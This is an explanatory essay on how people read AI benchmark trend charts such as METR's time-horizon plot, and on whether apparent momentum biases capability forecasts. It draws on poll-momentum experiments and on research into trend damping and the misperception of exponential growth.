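# How readers update on AI benchmark trend lines, and whether apparent momentum distorts capability forecasts

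## What a benchmark trend line shows and what momentum means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A chart of successive systems' scores against their release dates shows how well the best systems do now and how quickly they reached that level. AI forecasters use both, but the rate of improvement is harder to use because it bears on the future only if whatever produced the recent gains continues to do so. People disagree about how much weight to give it.

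Each dot on such a chart is one system's score with one harness, the software and tools the system uses to attempt the benchmark. The harness affects the score. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, chooses a harness for each new model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) pools results from 38 benchmarks and notes that scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses for different models. Part of the difference between two scores may therefore be due to the harnesses.

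Benchmark charts usually show a line as well as dots, either a record line or a trend line. A record line gives the best score that any system had reached by each date. It never falls, because a weaker new system leaves the record unchanged. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg draws one from METR's results for 26 models. A trend line is a curve that an analyst fits to scores over time and often extends into the future. The analyst chooses its shape. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their capability estimates for models that led the field at release. They found a rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and extended the line three years, to October 2028, in what they call a naive forecast. The forecast assumes that the trend stays linear.

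### What the vertical axes measure

The simplest chart shows one benchmark, with the share of tasks a system got right on a vertical axis from 0 to 100%. The usable range is often narrower. As Ho and colleagues point out, blind guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the questions can keep a very good system below 100%. Scores tend to follow a rough S-curve over time, rising slowly while nearly every task is too hard, then steeply, then leveling off near the top. A flat stretch at 95% is poor evidence that AI progress has slowed, because the score has almost no room left to rise. Even in the middle of the range, percentages don't measure how much more skilled one system is than another. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score 6/10 and 4/10 on a math test. The first is probably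 better at math, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

The research organization Epoch AI tries to get around the ceiling with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (41 in the edition it describes) into a single score per model. The method resembles item response theory, which statistically estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together, so doing well on hard benchmarks raises a model's score more. The scale has no maximum and no natural unit, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, but readers can compare gaps. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes even this, arguing that the spacing comes from the modeling assumptions.

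METR's chart, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the most famous in AI, has a length of time on its vertical axis. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it lacks reliable timings it uses estimates, as it did for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).
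2. An AI agent, meaning a model plus its harness, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

In Lee's summary, GPT-4 (March 2023) could manage tasks of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Numbers that far apart are hard to read on an ordinary axis, so the chart usually has a logarithmic one, where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A straight line on that axis means exponential growth, and its steepness shows how long the horizon takes to double. METR first put this doubling time at around seven months.

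The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the system can work unattended. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person. The two measures are easy to confuse. In May 2026 the newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, described METR as testing how long AI systems can "autonomously handle" difficult tasks, though it correctly reported the latest result as tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff, whom Thompson quotes, has said that people are "reading too much into the graph".

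The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is also closer to a new hire or freelancer than to someone who already knows the project.

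### Level, slope and change of slope

Two benchmarks, A and B, can have the same level today, say 60%, but different slopes. If A was at 40% six months ago and B was already at 60%, A has gained 20 points in half a year and B none. Scores from two dates aren't enough to tell whether a slope has changed. If A was at 20% a year ago, it has risen at a steady pace, but if it was at 35%, its pace has quadrupled from 5 points per half-year to 20. A claim of acceleration therefore requires scores from at least three dates, and many more when the scores are noisy.

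Working forecasters use all three quantities. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made in early 2026, of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The level was Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The slope was a little less than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent doublings had perhaps come faster than the long-run trend, so the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then arrived only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

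A claim that a trend line had steepened made news in November 2026, when METR published an investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly gets about twice as steep, and reasons that each more powerful model could bring the next one sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors.) Rodriguez therefore offers a mechanism for continued gains, while a reader who sees only the line has just its shape to go on. Apparent momentum is the impression, given by that shape, that gains will continue because there have been gains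 recently.

The impression of momentum depends partly on the axis. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons rise roughly exponentially with their capability score, so each year's steady gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The same progress is a straight line when plotted as capability scores or as time horizons on a logarithmic axis, but a steepening curve when the horizons are plotted on a linear axis in hours.

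### Momentum effect and distortion

Suppose that researchers show benchmark A to one group of readers and benchmark B to another, and ask both groups for the score six months from now. The first group answers 75% on average and the second 62%. (The numbers are invented.) The momentum effect is the difference in expectations between readers shown a recent gain and readers shown the same current level without one:

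momentum effect = forecast(60%, up from 40%) − forecast(60%, flat) = 75 − 62 = 13 points

The choice of comparison group matters because a flat line is itself evidence of a stall. A third group that saw only today's 60% and no history might well give an answer between those of the other two groups.

An effect of 13 points is no proof of error. If benchmarks that have risen lately do tend to keep rising, a reader who gave A and B the same forecast would be throwing away useful evidence. To call an expectation mistaken one needs a standard, and the standard here is the warranted forecast: the forecast that a stated statistical model gives from the data the reader was shown. Distortion is the gap between the two:

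distortion = reader's forecast − warranted forecast

The model has to be stated because different models give different answers from the same two dots. Four simple ones, applied to the invented readers, give these results:

| Model | Warranted forecast for A | Distortion for A | Warranted forecast for B | Distortion for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score stays where it is | 60% | +15 | 60% | +2 |
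| Half of the last gain repeats | 70% | +5 | 60% | +2 |
| The score follows an S-curve | 77% | −2 | 60% | +2 |
| The whole of the last gain repeats | 80% | −5 | 60% | +2 |

The S-curve row is calculated from odds. A score of 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and a score of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25 in six months. Growth by the same factor over the next six months gives odds of 27 to 8, or 77%, close to the straight line's 80%. After a year, the S-curve gives 88% and the straight line gives 100%. After eighteen months, the straight line gives 120%, which is impossible.

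Readers of benchmark A are far too optimistic by the standard in the first row and somewhat too cautious by the standard in the last, though the momentum effect is the same in every row. They also show trend damping, which means they forecast a smaller change than the past trend implies. For example, after a gain of 20 points, they expect 15 more. Whether damping is wise depends on how often benchmark trends fade, which experiments on readers alone can't show.

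### What the forecast is about

A reader who looks at benchmark A may be forecasting any of three things. The first is the next score on that benchmark, which is the easiest to check and the only one the table above covers.

Another is the underlying capability, the skill in programming or mathematics that the benchmark is meant to measure. Scores can diverge from skill when developers optimize their models for particular benchmarks, a limitation that Epoch AI concedes its index inherits. They can also diverge because benchmark designers favor tasks that a computer can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new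 AI evaluations in one of these tasks and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although gains on automatically checkable tasks had continued exponentially.

The remaining target is effects in the world (jobs automated, research sped up, money made), which are the furthest from what the chart measures. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors points out, in a note that METR published, that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. He compares the messier research tasks that arise in real work at such companies with METR's self-contained ones,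 so his comparison is evidence against carelessly using the trend line to forecast real-world effects, but much weaker evidence against the trend line as a record of scores.

Mixing up the targets can produce large disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human review, separates capability, deployment and societal transformation for this reason. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Distortion also has to be measured separately for each target, because a reader may be right that benchmark A will reach 75% and quite wrong about how that will affect the market for programmers.

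There are three competing views of how people read benchmark trend lines. The first is that readers see a rising line and expect more further gain than the data support. The closest experiments on this view concern opinion polls, not AI. The second is that readers infer too little from a rising line and underestimate gains that then continue. The third is that a benchmark line can't be read like a series of polls, because each poll samples the same defined group, such as a country's voters, while the dots on a benchmark chart are different products from different companies and don't represent any such group.

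## The case that readers take too much from a rising line

Good experimental evidence shows that a recent gain raises people's expectations. It is harder to show that the gain raises them too much, and nearly all the evidence on either point comes from outside AI. The most direct evidence comes from British politics. In *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations*, Barnfield (2023) used six survey experiments, with more than 14,000 people in total, to test whether people think a party is more likely to win when it has recently gained support than when it has the same support without a recent gain.

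There were reasons to expect voters to read too much into a rising poll. Psychologists had already found that when people learn a minority habit is spreading, they predict it will become the norm, however common it is at the moment. Sports fans also make a great deal of a goal scored just before half-time. But a poll, unlike a goal, is an estimate from a sample of one or two thousand people, and voters seem to know that polls are imprecise, so they might ignore small changes.

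### The poll experiments

In Study One, which covered three of the six experiments, Barnfield asked people to imagine a general election a few weeks away, with Party A polling at 44% and Party B at 40%. Respondents rated Party B's chance of winning from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). About half, chosen at random, also saw how the polls had changed over the past month. Party A was down 1 point, and Party B was up 3, 6 or 9 points depending on the experiment. The polling company YouGov ran the surveys in 2019 and 2020.

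| Gain shown for Party B | Respondents | Average rating, change not shown | Average rating, change shown | Momentum effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,632 | 4.34 | 4.84 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.69) |
| 6 points | 1,868 | 4.70 | 5.38 | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.83) |
| 9 points | 1,659 | 4.56 | 5.40 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.02) |

When a party was four points behind but had gained 6 or 9 points, the average respondent placed it slightly above the middle of the scale. Tripling the gain from 3 to 9 points increased the effect by only about two-thirds. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the party having gained at all.

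The comparison group in Study One saw no history, and its members may have imagined one. Study Two removed that possibility. In May 2022, 1,400 people saw two polls one after the other and rated the parties after each. There were two versions of the poll, one with Party B at 37% (and Party A at 45%) and one with Party B at 40% (and Party A at 44%), which made four possible sequences. The average ratings for Party B, worked out from Barnfield's regression coefficients, were:

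| Party B's two polls | Rating after the first poll | Rating after the second poll |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, then 40% | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| 40%, then 40% | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| 37%, then 37% | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| 40%, then 37% | 4.56 | 3.79 |

Barnfield's main estimate for this study is 0.74, but that compares the rising party with the party that stayed at 37%, so it includes the ordinary benefit of having more support. The momentum effect is about 0.40, the gap between the rising party and the party that polled 40% twice. Respondents who saw the leading party slip from 45% to 44% while its rival rose also gave it about half a point less than those who saw it at 44% both times.

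For Study Three, Barnfield recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that supplies survey respondents. Each person saw six invented polls of three-party races and rated one party in each. He randomly varied that party's rank, its politics, how close the race was, how soon the election was and whether the party had gained or lost support, so momentum can be compared directly with other influences on expectations. Compared with no change, a 3-point gain raised the rating by 0.59 and a 6-point gain raised it by 0.77. Losses had smaller effects, with a 3-point loss lowering the rating by 0.21 and a 6-point loss lowering it by 0.36. Being first rather than third raised the rating by 4.97, more than eight times as much as a 3-point gain.

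Barnfield's respondents reacted more to gains than to losses. This is relevant to AI because a line of record scores never falls, so the only changes its readers see are gains.

Study Four tested whether the effect survives when people care about the outcome. YouGov surveyed 6,724 people in June 2021, using the 6-point gain from Study One. The parties were either still A and B, Britain's Conservatives and Labour, or Canada's Conservatives and Liberals. Calculated from Barnfield's coefficients, the momentum effect for Labour was about 0.5 among Labour voters, 0.6 among Conservative voters and 0.8 among supporters of other parties. Conservative voters gave Labour a much lower chance overall, but they responded to its gain about as much as Labour voters did. In the Canadian version the effect shrank to between 0.2 and 0.4, and on its own it was statistically significant only among Labour voters.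 Barnfield suspects that people respond less when the setting is real but unfamiliar. People looking at a chart of an unfamiliar AI benchmark may be in much the same position, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect there than the A and B figures suggest.

### When a rise should lower the estimate

A momentum effect is a distortion only if it exceeds what the data justify. Study Two is the most useful of the experiments here because respondents rated the rising party higher than the party that polled 40% twice, though a simple reading of the statistics supports a lower rating.

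Suppose that each poll sampled 1,000 people. The standard error of the change between the polls, which measures how much two samples typically differ by chance, is:

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The 3-point rise is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Even if support hadn't changed, two polls would differ by at least that much about one time in six. If support was constant, both polls measured the same thing, so the best estimate is their average, 38.5%. For the party that polled 40% twice, the best estimate is 40%.

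Support does change between polls. Suppose true support typically moves by about 2 points from one poll to the next and is as likely to fall as to rise. The later poll then deserves more weight than the earlier one, and the best estimate for the rising party goes up to about 39.2%, which is still below 40%. Assuming larger movements brings the estimate closer to 40% but never above it, because the old reading of 37% can only lower it.

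The rising party deserves the higher rating only if gains tend to lead to more gains. On the same assumptions, about 1.4 points of its 3-point rise are probably real, and it would have to gain another three-fifths of that before election day just to match the steady party. Barnfield didn't test whether British parties that rise in the polls go on rising. His respondents may have been relying on a real pattern, but it would have to be strong enough to outweigh the less favorable evidence about where the party stood.

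Volatility can explain at most part of the respondents' judgments. Party B was behind, and volatile support gives a trailing party more chance of winning. Perhaps respondents sensibly took a recent change of 3 points as evidence of volatility and raised the chance of an upset without expecting the gains to continue. But a party that falls from 40% to 37% is just as volatile, and respondents rated it below the party that had been at 37% throughout. In Study Three, recent gains also helped parties that were already in first place, which volatility should have hurt.

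METR's chart is an AI case with some of the same features. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The new dot was above the old trend line, and Lee thinks it did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly 6 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit.

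A careful reader would give the earlier dots some weight in judging how good Opus 4.6 was, as in the poll calculation. The comparison is loose, because successive polls sample the same voters while successive dots are different systems. But it shows that a noisy high reading is a poor reason to raise the estimates of both the current level and the slope, since doing so counts the same possible error twice.

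### Reasons why gains might continue

Whether such readers are wrong depends on what makes the line rise. Barnfield proposes three mechanisms that might lead people to expect a party's gains to continue, but his experiments can't show which of them respondents had in mind.

One is *strategic momentum*, in which a party rises because it has found a policy or message that works and that it can keep using. Similarly, a company that finds a better way to train AI models can apply it again with more data and computing power. Newsroom America gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards its successes. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A steep line on a coding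 benchmark is therefore a reason to expect more progress in coding while the method keeps working, but a much weaker reason to expect the same in work that a computer can't grade.

In the second mechanism, which Barnfield calls *self-perpetuating*, a party's gain causes further gains because voters like to join a party that is growing. He considers the evidence for such bandwagons limited, but notes that people still believe in them, generally as something that affects others. An article in The Conversation is more favorable, citing research from the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany which suggests that some people do support a party because it is becoming more popular.

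In AI the loop may be stronger than in politics, because a rising line attracts money. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the chart will keep rising. To the extent that more computing power produces better models, investors' belief in the trend helps to sustain it. Rodriguez draws from Anthropic's steepening line the idea that more powerful models speed up the building of their successors, which would be a similar loop that doesn't depend on investors. The loop can also run in reverse, because if investors are funding growth on the strength of a rising line, a disappointing year could reduce the funding the industry needs for the next one.

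The remaining mechanism, *psychological momentum*, explains the least. A party that is doing well may campaign harder because its workers are encouraged, but an AI model doesn't do better on a test because its predecessor did well. A record might raise morale at the company or help it recruit, but that probably matters little compared with methods and money.

There are thus better reasons to expect continued gains in AI than in an invented election between Party A and Party B, so a momentum effect of the same size is less likely to be an error in AI forecasts. This is a serious problem for applying Barnfield's results to AI. But someone who looks only at the line doesn't know which mechanism is producing the gains. A new training method that improves every model once can produce the same two data points as a feedback loop that will improve them again next year. A reader who has looked into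 the causes may be justified in extending the line, but its steepness alone is a much weaker reason to do so.

### Recent values, steep slopes and smooth lines

Party politics may bring out habits that people don't show with plain numbers. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked participants to forecast series that a computer had generated from a known formula, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Because the experimenters knew the formula, they could calculate the best possible, or warranted, forecast and compare it with what people predicted. Barnfield's experiments have no warranted forecast to compare predictions against.

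In series of this kind, each value drifts back toward a long-run average:

best forecast of next value = average + persistence × (latest value − average)

Persistence is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one. At 1, the series doesn't drift back toward its average, and the best forecast is the latest value. In an invented example, a series has an average of 50, a latest value of 60 and a persistence of 0.4, so the best forecast is 54. Someone who treats the persistence as 0.7 will forecast 57, which is 3 too high. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people did err in this direction, overreacting to the latest value, and that they overreacted more when the series was less persistent and when the forecast was for a more distant period.

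The result about persistence limits how far this applies to benchmarks. Progress in AI is highly persistent because an ability that one model has shown rarely disappears from the field. The best score is therefore unlikely to drift back toward a long-run average, and people's errors were smallest on series like that. The finding of overreaction applies better to the temporary part of a measurement, such as the luck of one model on one set of tasks, which readers may treat as permanent. The result about distant periods is more worrying, because people often use benchmark charts to think about what will happen several years from now. The participants overreacted to a high value in series that had no trend, so the experiments don't directly test how people respond to a run of gains.

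*Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) asked people either to fit a straight line to a scatterplot or to judge one already drawn. People favored lines that were too steep in both tasks, and they were less accurate at judging a line than at fitting one. *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2021) also found that people overestimated slopes, although they were good at telling whether a cloud of dots was rising or falling, even after seeing it for a tenth of a second.

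Both pairs of results point to the same cause. Ordinary least squares, the usual statistical method, fits the line with the smallest total squared *vertical* distance to the dots. That makes sense for forecasting, where one knows the date and wants to predict the score. People seem to choose the line nearest to the dots in any direction, as if finding the long axis of the cloud. When the dots are scattered, that line is steeper than the least-squares line.

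The size of the bias depends on the scatter. Suppose the dots are spread equally far horizontally and vertically. If the correlation between date and score is 0.8, the long axis of the cloud is 25% steeper than the least-squares line, but if the correlation is 0.98, it is only 2% steeper. The bias should therefore be small on a chart where the dots lie close to a line and larger on one that shows every tested model. It also matters less when the analyst has drawn the trend line, as is common. Results from Braun and colleagues' judging task suggest that readers are poor at noticing when such a line is too steep.

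People also find a trend clearer when there is less noise around it. Ciccione and Dehaene's participants responded to the slope, the scatter and the number of dots together, in a way that closely matched the standard test of whether a trend is statistically significant. This is sensible, because the same slope is better evidence of a trend when the dots lie close to the line.

Readers sensibly put more trust in a steady trend, but a record line can mislead them by making progress look steadier than it was. Suppose that six models in a row score 40, 55, 48, 60, 52 and 61% on a benchmark. The record line, which shows the best score so far, goes 40, 55, 55, 60, 60 and 61, with every fall removed. That is a fair way to show what the best available system can do. But a reader who takes the smoothness as a sign that the next gain is assured is responding partly to how the analyst drew the chart.

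### How people received METR's chart

Those experiments used polls and artificial data. The evidence on AI itself is mainly reports of how people reacted to one chart, published by METR. Huckins (2026) interviewed METR's staff about the chart's reception for MIT Technology Review's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which reports Sydney Von Arx's remark that people read too much into it. One of the staff warned against relying on the chart but still expected the trend to hold.

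Someone can consistently think that the horizon will probably keep doubling, that the exact value for a new model is uncertain, and that the chart is a bad basis for large personal decisions. But this combination of views suggests that the staff's complaint was only partly about momentum. Much of it was about people misunderstanding what the chart measures, which they would also do if the line had been flat for a year.

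Press reports are ambiguous in the same way. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists who took the chart as proof that machines with general human abilities were close, safety advocates who took it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. None of those conclusions follows from a chart of programming and AI research tasks. The Indian Express's version of the report describes researchers and investors who search the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed. If many of them are looking for confirmation, the line does little to change their expectations in either direction.

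Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most forceful version of this complaint, arguing that the chart's popularity shows how easily flawed research can win over even experts when it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative." The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, had called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and a Google DeepMind engineer had said the chart was many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. These examples show that the chart is influential, but they don't establish that its influence comes from the slope rather than from what the latest systems can do, because no one in Witkin's account saw the same level of capability without the rising line.

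In spring 2025, METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to its chart and found that progress was even faster than it had reported a month before. People began posting predictions, including one that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take more than an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected that they were extrapolating from neatly drawn graphs.

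The later data don't fully support either side. In Lee's figures, the best model at the end of 2024, o1, had a horizon of 40 minutes. Doubling every seven months, as METR then estimated, would have raised that to less than three hours by February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. So anyone who had just extended METR's line would have greatly underestimated progress on METR's own tasks. But the prediction Marcus objected to was about messy tasks, and METR's chart includes few of those.

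The charge that readers take too much from a rising line is most plausible when they extend it to work of that kind. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected because he is comparing unlike tasks, but ratios that large still leave plenty of room for error. METR (2026) also warns that speculating about what a system with a horizon of months or years could do is "fraught," partly because most projects that take people months require collaboration, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained. It admits that the set of tasks it is sampling from isn't well defined, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

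### How much weight the experiments can bear

The case for a momentum effect is stronger than the case for distortion, but using either in an argument about AI is open to several objections. Barnfield's elections were imaginary, and respondents had little to go on except the numbers he gave them. When someone tells you that a party is up 3 points and then asks about its chances, you naturally assume that the 3 points matter. The problem is worse in Study Two, where people answered the same question twice and only the poll had changed. Study Three is less open to this objection because the change in the polls was one detail among several, and the effect there was no smaller.

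Barnfield mentions no payment for accuracy, so his respondents had little incentive to think about sampling error. An investor or a government official has more incentive. But paying for accuracy doesn't seem to remove the problem, since the participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments earned more for better forecasts and still overreacted.

The effects are also modest. In Study One, whether people saw the change explained between 1.6% and 5% of the variation in their ratings. If the scale is treated as a rough probability, an increase of 0.4 to 0.8 points is like moving from a 44% chance to somewhere between 48% and 52%. That could matter in a close election, but informed people differ by decades about when some AI developments will happen, and a bias of this size couldn't explain such differences. The effect might compound as people read a chart repeatedly, but they might just as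 easily get used to the rise and stop reacting to it. Barnfield calls for studies that follow voters over time, and notes that his results come only from Britain, where voters are used to elections with a clear winner.

Varying the time before the election might have shown whether people expected the party's gains to continue. If they did, a recent gain should help the party more when the election is months away than when it is tomorrow, because there is more time for further gains. Barnfield varied the timing in Study Three and found that it made almost no difference to ratings on average, but his article doesn't report whether it changed the effect of momentum. An experiment with AI charts could test this by asking for forecasts for several future dates.

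Such an experiment should also ask how far respondents expect the line to rise. Barnfield asked how likely a party was to win but not what share of the vote it would get, so we don't know how much his respondents expected its support to grow. Someone who sees a party climb from 37% to 40% may think it more likely to win and yet expect it to gain only one more point. That person shows both a momentum effect and trend damping, and if the party then gains another three points, they will have expected too little.

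## The case that readers take too little from it

Psychologists have found trend damping in experiments since at least the 1980s, though none of these experiments used AI charts. If readers of benchmark charts also damp trends, and AI systems keep improving at the old pace, their forecasts will be too low even if the rising line impresses them. These experiments can detect distortion better than the poll experiments can, because in most of them the experimenters generated the series and so knew the true trend.

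### Trend damping in the laboratory

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation. Unlike a simple regression, the students forecast values below the upward trend lines and above the downward ones.

The usual explanation for damping was that people start from the latest value and don't adjust far enough. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this against two other explanations. One was that damping is an artifact of experiments in which people see many series and pull each forecast toward the average trend. The other was that damping is a sensible habit, learned because growth usually runs into limits.

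In their second experiment, 299 British participants each saw 20 charts of 50 past sales figures, clicked where they thought the next eight would fall, and then saw the answers. Participants earned about a dollar, and the most accurate earned more. Every series was a straight line plus random noise. One group saw the five shallowest of eight slopes and the other saw the five steepest, so two slopes appeared in both sets. After Harvey and Reimers removed people with extreme answers, 243 remained. Some of the average slopes they forecast, in pixels per period, were:

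| True slope | Forecast slope, little noise | Forecast slope, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 3.8, seen among shallower lines | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8, seen among steeper lines | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People's forecasts for the steepest line were 13% too shallow when there was little noise and 21% too shallow when there was more. But their forecasts for the shallowest line were too steep, with twice the true slope when there was more noise. Adjusting too little from the latest value can't make a forecast too steep. People seem to shift every forecast toward a slope they regard as normal, and to shift it further when noise makes the true slope uncertain. The two rows for 3.8 show that the other lines in the experiment affected which slope people regarded as normal.

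The result could still have been an artifact, so in a third experiment 1,265 people each forecast a single series. They again damped straight and accelerating trends. They also overestimated a series that was leveling off, though this result disappeared when Harvey and Reimers put the extreme answers back in.

If people's idea of a normal slope comes from outside the laboratory, it should depend on their experience. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Keren in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had experienced higher inflation, damped it much less. By analogy, someone who has followed AI closely for several years may damp a benchmark trend less than a newcomer does. The two would then disagree about the same chart even if neither had misread it.

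### Exponential growth bias

People do worse when growth compounds, as it does in METR's time horizons. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people five yearly figures, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the figure five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half that.

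People do seem to recognize that such a series curves upward. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they extrapolate it exponentially but too slowly, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the series above, that means treating growth of 172% a year as if it were at most 22%. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found the same underestimation with graphs as with lists of numbers, though it was considerably smaller for falling series.

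Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a subject people cared about. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, they asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, so their estimates formed almost a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were estimating past cases, so caution about the future can't explain the error.

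People underestimate exponential growth much less when it is described as a doubling time. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same epidemic to some people as growing by 26% a day and to others as doubling every three days. The correct answer was about one million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and the share of people showing the bias was 90% in the first and 67% in the second. METR reports its trend as a doubling time, so people who read the text as well as the chart get the more helpful version, although most people given that version in the study still showed the bias.

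People were even worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. Slowing the epidemic from 26% a day to 9% would have prevented about 986,000 cases, but the median estimate was 8,600, or 82,000 when Schonger and Sele expressed the change in doubling times. Readers face a similar problem when they hear that AI progress has sped up. After two years, a 12-hour time horizon reaches about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months and about 770 hours if it doubles every four.

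### Linear axes, logarithmic axes and smoothed lines

On a logarithmic axis, readers only have to extend a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. Two pandemic experiments nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about logarithmic axes, which might be expected to remove most of the bias.

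In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 people the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). The true answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic, and it ended either at 1,000, which suited the data, or at 10,000, which left room for a more advanced outbreak. Forecasts fell furthest short on the linear axis that ended at 10,000, where the whole curve took up no more than the bottom tenth of the chart. They were much more accurate on logarithmic axes, and about right for the epidemic that grew most slowly.

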